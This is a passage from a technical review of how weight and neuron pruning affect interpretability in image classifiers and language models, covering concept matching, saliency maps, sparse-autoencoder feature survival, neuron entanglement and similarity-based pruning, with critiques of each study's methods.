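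Interpretable neurons were counted after the remaining weights were reset to their random starting values, but before any further training. CLIP-Dissect labeled the neurons by comparing each neuron's responses across many pictures with how well CLIP matches each picture to a word. The number of interpretable neurons in the last group of layers increased as pruning progressed. Since the remaining weights had not been trained after the reset, the increase could only come from which weights were removed.

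Khan and colleagues explain this with Zhou and colleagues' idea that masking is a form of training. That idea could also explain why Bebchuk and Shavit's codes also appeared when they masked an untrained network. But most of the new matches were with simple concepts such as colours, and fewer neurons matched textures than before.

A simpler reason could be that each neuron has so few inputs left. Most filters in the last group of layers of a standard ResNet-18 have 4,608 input weights, and keeping 1.7% of them leaves about 77. A neuron with so few inputs may follow something as simple as a colour, whichever weights remain. The case study doesn't include random masks of the same size, which would show whether the choice of weights matters. Either way, the number of neurons that match a concept can rise in a network that hasn't been trained with its remaining weights, so it doesn't measure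 how much useful structure the network has learned.

### Concepts in lightly and heavily pruned networks

Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, suggest that the amount of pruning matters well before accuracy falls. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and removed up to 70% of its weights, ranking them by magnitude across the whole network. They reset the surviving weights to their original starting values before retraining, although they call the retraining fine-tuning. In their conclusion they describe the pruning as structured, but they removed individual weights rather than whole filters.

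To find the concepts behind a class, they used a method called CRAFT. It cuts the pictures that the network assigns to the class into patches and records the activations for each patch. It then breaks these activations down into a fixed number of patterns, ten in this case, and estimates how much each pattern affects the network's output. The researchers judged the patterns by looking at the patches that went with them. Their detailed results cover one class, parachutes:

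| Weights removed | Accuracy, all classes | Most important concept for parachutes | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.15% | Bright canopies against a blue sky | 0.495 |
| 10% | 83.08% | Small parachutes in a clear sky | 0.449 |
| 20% | 84.31% | Close-ups of canopies in several colours | 0.374 |
| 30% | 85.58% | Yellow canopies together with red-and-white patterns | 0.358 |
| 50% | 84.99% | Red canopy sections and multicoloured parachutes | 0.320 |
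| 70% | 83.99% | Suspension lines, stripes and canopies | 0.363 |

Suwal and colleagues conclude that light pruning keeps the concepts distinct, but that unrelated things start to merge once 30% is pruned. At 30%, the second most important concept showed water and shorelines. At 70%, most concepts other than the first combined unrelated textures, text and structures. The researchers suggest that heavy pruning forces different visual patterns into fewer groups of activations.

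This is the closest any of the image studies comes to finding more mixing, but the evidence is weak. CRAFT produced ten patterns at every pruning ratio, so it couldn't show that the number of groups had fallen. The pictures could also differ between networks, because those used for each network were the ones it classified as parachutes. The change is also less sharp than the conclusion suggests, since some of the less important concepts at 20% already included people and equipment.

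A CRAFT concept is a pattern across many neurons, so two features could merge into one pattern without the individual neurons becoming more mixed, or stay distinct even if the neurons did.

Suwal and colleagues also studied saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the network's output. One kind used the gradient at the picture itself, and the other used integrated gradients, the method behind Plettscher's mixing score. Both kinds became more concentrated on a few pixels with pruning, and the improvement levelled off after about 10% pruning for the gradient maps and 20% for the integrated-gradients maps.

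To test the maps, they removed the pixels with the highest values first and measured how fast the network's accuracy fell. A fast fall means the map had found pixels the network relied on. The simple gradient maps were best at 20% pruning. The integrated-gradients maps hardly changed up to 20% and were best at 50% to 70%, where Suwal and colleagues had judged the concepts to be the most muddled. The best pruning ratio therefore depends on the measure.

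In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) compared four ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT-B/32 and SwinV2. In each round, they ranked weights across the whole network and removed the smallest 20%. They then continued training the remaining weights from their trained values, repeating the original learning-rate schedule, the approach that worked well for Renda and colleagues.

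They scored saliency maps against hand-drawn outlines of the objects in the pictures. One score is the share of the map's total value that lies inside the outline. The other is the share of the map's n highest-valued pixels that lie inside the outline, where n is the number of pixels in the object.

Cassano and colleagues looked for "sweet spots", pruning ratios at which both accuracy and these scores improve. ResNet-18 had one at 15% and ResNet-50 at 25.8%. SwinV2 had a partial one at 50%, where one score got worse, and ViT-B/32 had none. The exact ratios are hard to interpret, because removing 20% of the remaining weights per round gives ratios of 20%, 36% and 49%, not 15% or 25.8%. With many pruning ratios and several scores, some ratios would look good by chance, and the paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between training runs.

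At higher pruning ratios, the scores for the two ResNets stayed level or rose while accuracy fell. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods* (2023) reports a less favourable result for a bird classifier. The unpruned network focused on the bird's body, but a version with about 23% of the weights also highlighted the background. The pruned networks used different concepts to recognise the same species. A neuron can thus keep its best label, as many did in Frankle and Bau's networks, while the output comes to depend on other concepts.

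Saliency maps are an even less direct measure of mixing than concept matches. They show which parts of an image affect the network's output, but two networks with identical maps could have very different hidden neurons.

### The effect of fine-tuning alone

Most of these comparisons don't separate the effect of pruning from the effect of the training that follows. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) separates the two for DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, by fine-tuning an unpruned copy in the same way as the pruned ones. The pruning removed individual weights, and fine-tuning lasted two epochs.

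For each of 100 classes, Zhang selected the 50 neurons in the last block's feed-forward layer with the largest estimated effect on the network's score for that class. Discriminability measures how well a neuron's activation separates the class from other pictures, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation). Label entropy measures how widely a neuron's responses are spread over the thousand classes. A neuron that responded equally to about 25 classes would have an entropy of 3.23, compared with 3.40 for about 30 classes and 3.80 for about 45.

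| Network | Accuracy | Discriminability | Label entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned, original | 83.7% | 0.853 | 3.23 |
| Unpruned, fine-tuned | 81.6% | 0.773 | 3.40 |
| 70% removed by magnitude, fine-tuned | 80.3% | 0.796 | 3.25 |
| 70% removed by Wanda, fine-tuned | 80.4% | 0.791 | 3.39 |
| 90% removed by Wanda, fine-tuned | 61.5% | 0.774 | 3.80 |

The neurons in the magnitude-pruned network were slightly more selective on both measures than those in the network that was only fine-tuned (second row). Discriminability fell from 0.853 to 0.796 with magnitude pruning, but it fell further, to 0.773, with fine-tuning alone, so the drop is not evidence that pruning made the neurons less selective.

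At a pruning ratio of 70%, however, the direction of the effect depends on both the network and the retraining. Zhang also took a network with 70% of its weights removed by Wanda and retrained it to match the original network's outputs instead of learning from labels. The original network is the right comparison for this method because its outputs already match the target exactly. Discriminability fell from 0.853 to 0.818 and label entropy rose from 3.23 to 3.55, so these neurons became less selective. In DeiT-B, a related transformer, pruning lowered discriminability even compared with a fine-tuned copy.

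At 90% pruning, neurons responded to more classes with either kind of retraining, but accuracy had also fallen by about 20 points. This agrees with Frankle and Bau's finding that interpretability declines once accuracy drops.

A neuron can respond to many classes without mixing unrelated features. ImageNet has about 120 dog breeds, and a neuron that responded equally to all of them and to nothing else would have an entropy of 4.79, higher than any average in the table. Entropy is more useful for comparing versions of one network than for deciding whether a particular neuron mixes unrelated features.

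Zhang also looked for each class's circuit, the smallest set of components that could reproduce the network's decisions about that class. These circuits contained 15.0% of the components in the original network and between 15.6% and 15.9% in four networks pruned with Wanda. In a separate comparison, magnitude pruning at 70% increased this share by 2.1 percentage points. Components that appeared in at least 90% of the class circuits made up 17.7% of an average circuit before pruning and 19.7% after pruning removed 90% of the weights, so pruning didn't separate the classes from each other.

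Gao and colleagues trained language models with sparse weights, and these models did have smaller circuits. Zhang suggests that a network trained with sparse connections can organise itself around them, whereas pruning removes weights from a network that is already organised.

### After the removal of whole filters

No published study seems to have applied network dissection to a classifier after removing filters by weight size, the experiment that Frankle and Bau called for. In the closest study, *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) pruned GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, by removing either single weights, whole filters or input channels, and retrained most of the pruned networks for 50 epochs. They describe ranking by weight size only for the single weights.

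The interpretability score is high if the images that strongly activate a filter look alike and differ from those that activate it weakly. The correlation between this score and the pruning ratio was 0.092, which the paper treats as no relationship. This single figure covers the whole set of networks, so it could hide a change that occurred only after filter pruning.

The score is also a poor guide to how well a network works. Some networks that hadn't been retrained after pruning scored high even though their accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among a thousand classes. Von Rad and Seuffert point out that a network can have both a high score and low accuracy, since filters that respond only to colours would be easy to understand but nearly useless for the task. Khan and colleagues' count can also be high in a network that can no longer do its task.

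In *Demystifying Neural Network Filter Pruning*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018) removed the filters with the smallest weights from a late layer of a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, then retrained the network. Every 100 training steps, they visualized what four randomly chosen surviving filters responded to. For each filter, they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the image to increase the filter's activation. Most of the resulting images changed dramatically over the course of retraining, and one went from resembling a cat to resembling a deer.

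Qin and colleagues take the change in the pictures as a sign that the magnitude rule had deleted filters with important functions, which the remaining filters then had to take over. That would mean the remaining filters mostly replaced their old features rather than mixing them with new ones, but this method can't distinguish the two. It produces one picture per filter, so a filter that responded to both cats and deer could produce a picture of either, depending on the noise. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole change, because the pictures stayed the same when the researchers removed filters that resembled each other instead of small ones.

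Garg, Panda and Roy (2018), in *A Low Effort Approach to Structured CNN Design Using PCA*, studied the first layer of a small three-layer CIFAR-10 network, where the weights of the 32 filters can be viewed as small pictures. They tried removing each filter in turn and retraining, permanently deleted the one whose removal reduced accuracy least, and repeated this. One or more of the remaining filters often seemed to take on the deleted pattern. In one case, a diagonal checkerboard became more pronounced in a filter that already resembled the deleted one. The filter most similar to the deleted one was often, but not always, the one that changed most.

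The two-feature model predicts this for a remaining neuron that already overlaps with the lost feature. But a filter that becomes more like a near-duplicate isn't necessarily more mixed, and Garg and colleagues judged the changes by eye. They also chose filters by the loss in accuracy rather than by weight size, so the results might differ for filters with small weights.

Which filters are removed can also change the average before any retraining. *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression* (Abbasi-Asl, 2017) pruned filters from AlexNet according to how much accuracy the network lost without each one. Of the first 20 filters removed from each layer, 17 in the first layer and 14 in the second were selective for colour. The remaining filters were therefore more often selective for shape than the original set, even if none of them had changed.

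## Language models pruned without retraining

Researchers retrained most of the pruned image classifiers before examining them, but retraining a language model takes a lot of compute, and several studies of pruned language models skip it. These studies removed individual weights and kept every neuron. Their results show the immediate effect of removing weights, before the neurons could relearn lost features.

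### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This auxiliary network learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Borobia and colleagues used this kind:

z = TopK(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations at one layer for one token. The encoder computes a value for every feature in the dictionary, and TopK keeps the 64 largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training adjusts both matrices to bring x̂ as close as possible to x. In Gemma 3 1B, x has 1,152 numbers and the dictionary has 9,216 features, so the average feature is active for 0.7% of tokens.

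Borobia and colleagues trained separate SAEs on each original model and each of its pruned versions, then compared the feature directions. Two features match if each is the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Such matches almost never occur by chance, because two random directions in 1,152 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03. The survival rate is the share of the original model's features that have a match in the pruned model.

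### Which features survived

The study compared magnitude pruning with Wanda. As Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, write it, Wanda gives the weight from input j to neuron i the score

S_ij = |W_ij|·‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the length of the list of values that input j takes over some sample text. A weight of 0.2 on an input with length 10 scores 2, so Wanda keeps it in preference to a weight of 0.8 on an input with length 1. Magnitude pruning would do the opposite.

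Borobia and colleagues also divided each original model's features into five equal groups by how often they were active. The table shows survival rates for all features and for the groups that were active least and most often.

| Model | Weights removed | All features | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30%, magnitude | 52.1% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30%, Wanda | 66.9% | 85.2% | 35.1% |
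| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, Wanda | 30.6% | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, magnitude | 21.3% | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, Wanda | 79.4% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50%, magnitude | 51.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50%, Wanda | 71.1% | 91.3% | 22.9% |

More features survived with Wanda than with magnitude pruning at the same pruning ratio, but the model didn't always perform better. At pruning ratios of 20% to 40%, Gemma 3 had higher perplexity with Wanda than with magnitude pruning.

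Rare features survived more often than frequent ones in every row. In 11 of 17 combinations of model, method and pruning ratio, the survival rate fell at each step from the rarest group to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features depend on weights shared with many other features, which would make the frequent features easier to disturb. They conclude that pruning acts as a kind of feature selection, removing generic features and keeping specialised ones.

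### Survival or a shared starting point?

These survival rates look too high given another result from the same study. Borobia and colleagues also trained several SAEs on the same model with different random seeds, which set the starting weights, and only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched between seeds. For the unpruned Gemma 3, the figure was 2.7%, yet 73% of its features matched those of a version with 20% of its weights pruned by magnitude. Pruning a model shouldn't make two SAEs more alike than leaving it unchanged, so most of these matches probably have a cause other than features surviving pruning.

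The seed is the most obvious possible cause. Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference when they compared different models. If both SAEs started from seed 0, their dictionaries would have been identical before training, and each feature would have had a cosine similarity of 1 with its counterpart. The survival rate would then have started at 100% and fallen only as training moved the dictionaries apart.

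Borobia and colleagues don't raise this possibility. They treat the average match between seeds, 2.8%, as a floor, and take survival rates 18 to 29 times as high as evidence that they measured real effects of pruning. But that floor comes from SAEs with different starting points. If the SAEs being compared shared a starting point, the right baseline would be the match between two SAEs trained from that point on different text, both on the unpruned model.

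Starting both SAEs from the same weights would inflate measured survival most for rare features. In a TopK SAE, a feature's direction gets a training signal only from tokens where the feature is active. The average feature is active about 14 times in a batch of 2,048 tokens, but a feature active on one token in 100,000 appears in about one batch in 50. Its directions in the two SAEs could match because training had not moved either one far, whatever pruning did to the model.

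Some evidence suggests that SAE features move slowly during training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tracked an SAE of a different type. After 5% of its training, it explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end, but most feature directions were still close to their random starting values. By then it had trained for roughly 6,100 steps at a learning rate of 0.0002. Borobia and colleagues trained for up to 20,000 steps, but their learning rate started at 0.00005 and declined. The sum of the learning rates over all steps is about 0.5 for their SAEs, compared with 1.2 for the first 5% of the other SAE's training. If the two studies used similar optimisers, many of the features in the pruning study may not have moved far.

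Short training could also explain why so few features matched between seeds. Borobia and colleagues say a low rate is expected for TopK SAEs with large dictionaries. However, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with the same 64 active features per token and a larger dictionary of 16,384 features. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs at the same cosine threshold. They didn't require matches to be mutual, but strict one-to-one matching gave nearly the same result.

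Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, with different random seeds shared 42% of their features, and that longer training increased the overlap. They used eight billion tokens of training data, whereas Borobia and colleagues used 1.5 million, repeated many times.

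In these studies, rare features were generally the least reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs were active for 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for those that reappeared in at most 5%. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, all nine seeds shared the most frequent features and none shared the rarest, although many unshared features were fairly frequent. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose features varied widely in frequency, and the SAEs recovered almost none except the most frequent. Pruning is unlikely to reverse this pattern, but a shared starting point easily could.

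Rare features also survived more often than frequent ones in badly damaged models. Removing half of Gemma 3's weights by magnitude pruning raised its perplexity above a million, worse than choosing at random from its vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. Even so, 22.5% of the rarest features survived, compared with 0.1% of the most frequent.

Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem with an earlier study that matched features between neighbouring layers. They learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, started from the same seed, and they warn that the study's success probably depended on this.

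The higher survival of rare features may still be real, since frequent features may be more fragile. A shared starting point for the SAEs also doesn't explain why Wanda did better than magnitude pruning, because both comparisons would have had the same advantage. Training the pruned models' SAEs from other seeds, or measuring how far each direction had moved from its starting value, would help to settle the question.

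### Do surviving features matter more?

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving features had more influence on a model's output. They switched off features one at a time, using the 100 with the closest matches after pruning and the 100 with the worst. For each feature, they replaced the layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the unpruned Gemma 3, the average change was 0.695 for the features with the closest matches and 0.696 for those with the worst. They conclude that whether a feature survives pruning doesn't predict its importance.

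But the SAE did not explain 37% of the variance in that layer, so its reconstruction would change the predictions even with every feature left on. If the comparison was with the untouched model, most of the 0.695 probably comes from this reconstruction error, and the test could hardly detect the effect of a single feature.

### When an old SAE still works

Starting points matter less if researchers keep one trained SAE and apply it to both versions of a model. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, worked out when this should be safe. Suppose pruning changes an activation x by δ. The SAE then has a different target, which has moved by ‖δ‖. If the SAE's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, the output moves by at most L‖δ‖. The reconstruction error can therefore grow by at most (1 + L)‖δ‖. For errors averaged over many tokens,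 their bound is equivalent to

√(error after) ≤ √(error before) + (1 + L)·ε

where ε² is the average of ‖δ‖². They call ε² the perturbation energy. For one layer with inputs x_in, it is the average of ‖ΔW·x_in‖², where ΔW contains the weights that pruning removed, with their signs reversed.

The three pruning methods they compared approximate this quantity in different ways. Magnitude pruning minimises the sum of the squared removed weights and ignores the inputs. Wanda includes the size of each input but treats the inputs separately. SparseGPT estimates how removing weights changes the layer's output, and also accounts for correlations between inputs. If two inputs are always equal and a neuron gives them weights of 0.5 and −0.5, removing both weights leaves the neuron's sum unchanged, while removing only one changes it. Wanda's scores don't distinguish these cases.

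To test the theory, Gupte and colleagues pruned half the weights in four language models and applied existing SAEs without retraining anything. The table shows averages over all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B.

| Measure | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.881 | 0.793 | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Feature absorption (lower is better) | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
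| Spurious correlation removal | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Feature absorption occurs when a general feature fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may not activate on "short" because another feature already covers that word. The spurious-correlation test starts with a classifier that has learned a shortcut, such as guessing someone's profession from their gender, and measures how much less it relies on that shortcut when researchers switch off the SAE features linked to gender. The last test switches off the features for one class, such as book reviews, and checks whether the classifier for that class gets worse while those for other classes don't.

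Magnitude pruning reduced the scores on the last two tests by 36% and 71%, although the SAE still explained most of the variance. Checking reconstruction alone would have missed much of this damage. Absorption hardly changed under any method.

The results only partly support the theory. Magnitude pruning had about twice the perturbation energy of the other two methods and did the most damage overall, as expected. SparseGPT had the lowest energy, so it should have done best, but Wanda beat it on eight of the nine measures for Gemma 2 2B. Gupte and colleagues write that magnitude pruning did worst on every measure in every layer, but their results include exceptions. In layers 22 and 23, the SAE removed spurious correlations better after magnitude pruning than before pruning.

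The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so a high perturbation energy allows a large increase but doesn't guarantee one. The formula also requires a finite L. Gupte and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 use an activation function called JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. A tiny change in input can therefore make the output jump. No finite L covers such a jump, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to the SAEs in the main test.

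A layer's perturbation energy does not predict how much pruning damages it. Gupte and colleagues found that the middle layers were the most sensitive overall, even though they had the lowest perturbation energy. They suggest that changes from earlier layers accumulate. Which layers are most sensitive also depends on the measure, since magnitude pruning reduced explained variance more in the late layers than in the middle ones.

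Borobia and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test with an official SAE for Gemma 3. After Wanda removed half of the weights, the share of variance the SAE failed to explain rose from 1.1% to only 2.4%. They recommend that people who prune with Wanda keep using their existing SAEs up to moderate pruning ratios. But the same pruning raised perplexity from 64 to 34,020, so the SAE was accurately reconstructing the activity of a model that could barely predict text.

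Even in an unpruned model, good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal ones. They scored about as well as normal SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). An SAE can therefore pass common tests on a pruned model without having found the features the model uses.

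### Surviving features and mixed neurons

Even a reliable survival rate wouldn't measure how much each neuron mixes features. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one feature. If pruning rotates both directions by 44 degrees, they become (0.72, 0.69) and (−0.69, 0.72). Each is still the nearest neighbour of its original, with a cosine of 0.72, so both features count as surviving. But each neuron now responds almost equally to both, and Plettscher's mixing score rises from 1 to 1.97.

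A layer can also lose features without its neurons becoming less mixed. If 100 features are spread evenly over 50 neurons and half of the features disappear, each neuron may still respond to several of the remaining ones.

The SAEs in these pruning studies mostly read the residual stream, the list of numbers that passes from one transformer layer to the next. Lo and colleagues studied the same kind of units. The neurons inside the feed-forward layers are closer to what neuron pruning removes, but a feature's survival in the residual stream doesn't show what those neurons respond to.

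### Entangled neurons

Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, did study individual neurons in feed-forward layers. They recorded each neuron's weighted sum over many tokens, shifted and scaled the values to have mean 0 and variance 1, and compared their distribution with a Gaussian (the bell curve). Their measure is the Wasserstein distance:

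W = ∫|F⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p)| dp

Here p runs from 0 to 1, F⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the neuron's outputs lie, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the corresponding value for the Gaussian. In practice, this means sorting equal numbers of values from both distributions, pairing them in order and averaging the gaps.

Most neurons were close to Gaussian. One randomly chosen neuron in Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.050 from Gaussian, while one of the most unusual had 0.524. Every feed-forward block had a small group of neurons with high distances. Sawmya and colleagues called these neurons highly entangled and used the top 3% in their main experiments.

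In Llama-3-8B, they used SparseGPT to prune the input weights of only this 3%. Perplexity rose much more than when they pruned a random 3% of neurons, and also more than when they pruned the 3% with the largest average weights. When they removed at least 95% of the entangled neurons' weights, the model's performance on reasoning and mathematics tests collapsed, even though removing 95% takes out less than 3% of the weights in the affected layers. Pruning random neurons in the same way left most of the model's abilities intact.

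This is a problem for the magnitude rule because these neurons don't have large weights. In one layer of Pythia-1.4B with 8,192 neurons, only one of the top 3% by Wasserstein distance was also in the top 3% by average weight size, while chance would give about seven. Overall, neurons with higher distances had slightly smaller weights. Ranking neurons by magnitude score would therefore not protect them. However, the experiment removed some of their weights rather than whole neurons, and retraining might have repaired some of the damage.

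Protecting the entangled neurons didn't help either. Sawmya and colleagues removed 80% of Llama-2-7B's weights but left the most entangled 3% of neurons untouched, so the rest lost about 82.5% of their weights. Perplexity was 40.4, compared with 33.3 when all neurons lost the same share. When they removed 50% of the weights, the difference was tiny, 6.26 against 6.22. The harm from pruning the other neurons more heavily evidently outweighed any benefit of protecting the entangled ones.

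### Does the distance measure mixing?

Sawmya and colleagues consider these neurons especially mixed because they often produce very different outputs for similar inputs. They measure this by dividing the difference between two outputs by the difference between the corresponding inputs, after scaling both, and averaging over many pairs. The result correlates strongly with the Wasserstein distance, but part of the correlation may be built into the measure, because it scales output differences by their median. If all pairs of inputs were equally far apart, the result would be the average output difference divided by the median one, which depends only on the shape of the output distribution.

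Neither measure gives the number of features a neuron encodes. A neuron that outputs 1 when a single feature is present, in 5% of inputs, and 0 otherwise is perfectly monosemantic, but its Wasserstein distance is about 0.82, higher than that of the entangled example in Llama-2-7B. A neuron that adds up hundreds of small, independent features would have a nearly Gaussian output and a distance close to zero. Plettscher's mixing score would be 1 for the first neuron and several hundred for the second, ranking them in the opposite order.

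Some high-distance neurons may still be mixed. Sawmya and colleagues divided a layer's inputs into 16 clusters and gave each cluster its own pruned copy of the weights, so that each copy handled less varied inputs. Nearly every neuron was more accurate than with a single pruned copy, and the entangled neurons tended to improve most. We would expect this if they combine several features that occur in different kinds of text, but a single feature with a complicated pattern could have the same effect.

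Pruning without retraining also made the outputs of entangled neurons more Gaussian. By this measure, the neurons became less entangled, even as the model's performance got worse. Sawmya and colleagues interpret the change as damage, because a neuron with fewer weights can no longer reproduce its original, irregular pattern of outputs.

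## Removing duplicate neurons instead of small ones

The magnitude score depends only on a neuron's own weights, so it doesn't measure whether another neuron has the same function. Similarity-based pruning identifies neurons that nearly duplicate each other and removes the extra copies. When a layer contains duplicates, the two methods can delete different features.

### Two copies and one small neuron

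Take a layer of three ReLU neurons without biases. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are never negative, and each carries one feature.

| Neuron | Input weights | Magnitude score | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| B | 0.8, 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0.2 | 0.1 | 8 |

The network's output is 1.6x₁ + 1.6x₂. The magnitude rule deletes C, which leaves only 1.6x₁. The similarity rule deletes B. If we then double A's output weight to 2, the output is still 1.6x₁ + 1.6x₂.

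After pruning by the similarity rule, the output needs no repair, and each remaining neuron still responds to one feature. After pruning by the magnitude rule, retraining can restore the output by raising the weights of A and B on x₂ until they equal those on x₁. Both neurons then respond equally to both features, and Plettscher's mixing score rises from 1 to 2, even though there are two neurons for two features. A and B have the same input and output weights, so every training step changes them in the same way and neither can specialise in one feature.

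If the copies differed slightly, one of them could switch to encoding x₂, and neither neuron would mix the two features. If the next layer needed x₁ and x₂ separately, two identical neurons couldn't supply both, and at least some of the information would stay lost. The magnitude rule can therefore cause either mixing or loss here, while the similarity rule avoids both as long as there are duplicates to remove.

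The similarity rule has no such advantage once the exact duplicates are gone. Suppose the two features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and equal variance, and the neurons are linear. A neuron that responds equally to both features then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with a neuron that responds only to the first feature. If the single-feature neuron is deleted, the mixed one remains. Two neurons that compute the sum and the difference of the features have a similarity of zero, so the rule keeps both, although both are mixed.

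### Accuracy without retraining

Srinivas and Babu (2015), in *Data-free Parameter Pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, worked out how much the output can change when the neurons are not exact copies. If we delete neuron j and add its output weight v_j to that of neuron i, the change is at most

|v_j|·|w_i − w_j|·|x|

where w_i and w_j are the lists of input weights, including biases. Their method repeatedly merges the pair with the smallest v_j²·|w_i − w_j|². For ReLU neurons, they first scale the input weights to the same length and adjust the output weights to match, so that a rescaled copy also counts as a duplicate.

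They tested this on a 500-neuron layer of a handwritten digit classifier that was 99.06% accurate before pruning. They didn't retrain the classifier afterward.

| Neurons removed | Smallest weights first | Random | Similar neurons merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 98.63% | 97.81% | 98.98% |
| 440 | 94.32% | 89.25% | 97.99% |
| 470 | 62.06% | 69.82% | 94.18% |

Merging performed far better under heavy pruning, but only the merged networks had their output weights adjusted. In a smaller test on spam detection, Srinivas and Babu found that their method failed completely without this adjustment. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the adjustment rather than the choice of neurons. *Neuron Merging* (2020) describes a way to transfer a deleted neuron's contribution to the most similar remaining neuron, regardless of which rule chose the neuron to delete. A fairer comparison would also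 use this method when pruning by magnitude.

In *Cut Less, Fold More*, Saukh, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of pruning with folding, which groups each layer's neurons into clusters with similar weights and replaces each cluster with its average. They prove that folding with one extra neuron always keeps the weight matrix at least as close to the original as pruning does. Pruning in effect replaces the deleted neurons' weights with zeros. Folding can put those neurons in one cluster and use the extra neuron for their average, which is at least as close to them as zero is.

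Across more than a thousand image classifiers, folding usually preserved accuracy better than removing the smallest neurons, and it remained ahead after one to five epochs of fine-tuning. Saukh and colleagues also compressed the feed-forward layers of 18 small language models, without retraining. Folding gave lower perplexity in 16 of them at a pruning ratio of 20% and in 15 at 50%. All the exceptions were among the six models trained with the lowest learning rate. At 50%, both methods left perplexity above 160, so even the better models were badly damaged.

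*Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (Kuniya and Ohkubo, 2026) treats choosing which neurons to merge and merging them as separate steps. In digit classifiers, weights were the better guide to which neurons to merge, while activations were more useful for calculating the merged neuron's weights.

Some similarity rules choose almost the same neurons as the magnitude rule. *Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2018) deleted the filters with the smallest total distance to the other filters in their layer, on the grounds that the others could replace them. *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2020) found that this ranking had a correlation above 0.9 with rankings by filter size in most layers.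 In one layer of VGG-16, both rules picked the same eight filters to delete first. Huang and colleagues explain that trained filters are scattered around zero, so the filter closest to their centre is usually also the smallest. Cosine similarity avoids this overlap because it ignores the length of the weight vectors.

None of these comparisons measured what the remaining neurons responded to.

### Networks that draw a picture

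In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (June 2026), Do, Shah and colleagues used similarity-based pruning to look for cleaner features. Each of their networks draws one picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the pixel's colour. The main targets are a skull, a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing among randomly altered networks. The original Picbreeder networks are sparse and have recognisable parts, whereas ordinary training usually produces networks that draw the same pictures with tangled features.

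A neuron's feature map is the list of its activations at every pixel. For neurons k and j in the same layer, with maps f_k and f_j, the similarity score is the cosine

S_kj = f_k·f_j / (|f_k||f_j|)

The method pairs each neuron with its most similar neighbour. If their similarity exceeds a threshold, it deletes one of the two at random by setting all its input and output weights to zero. It doesn't add the deleted neuron's output weights to the remaining neuron's, so fine-tuning has to compensate for the deletion. The method then repeats these steps.

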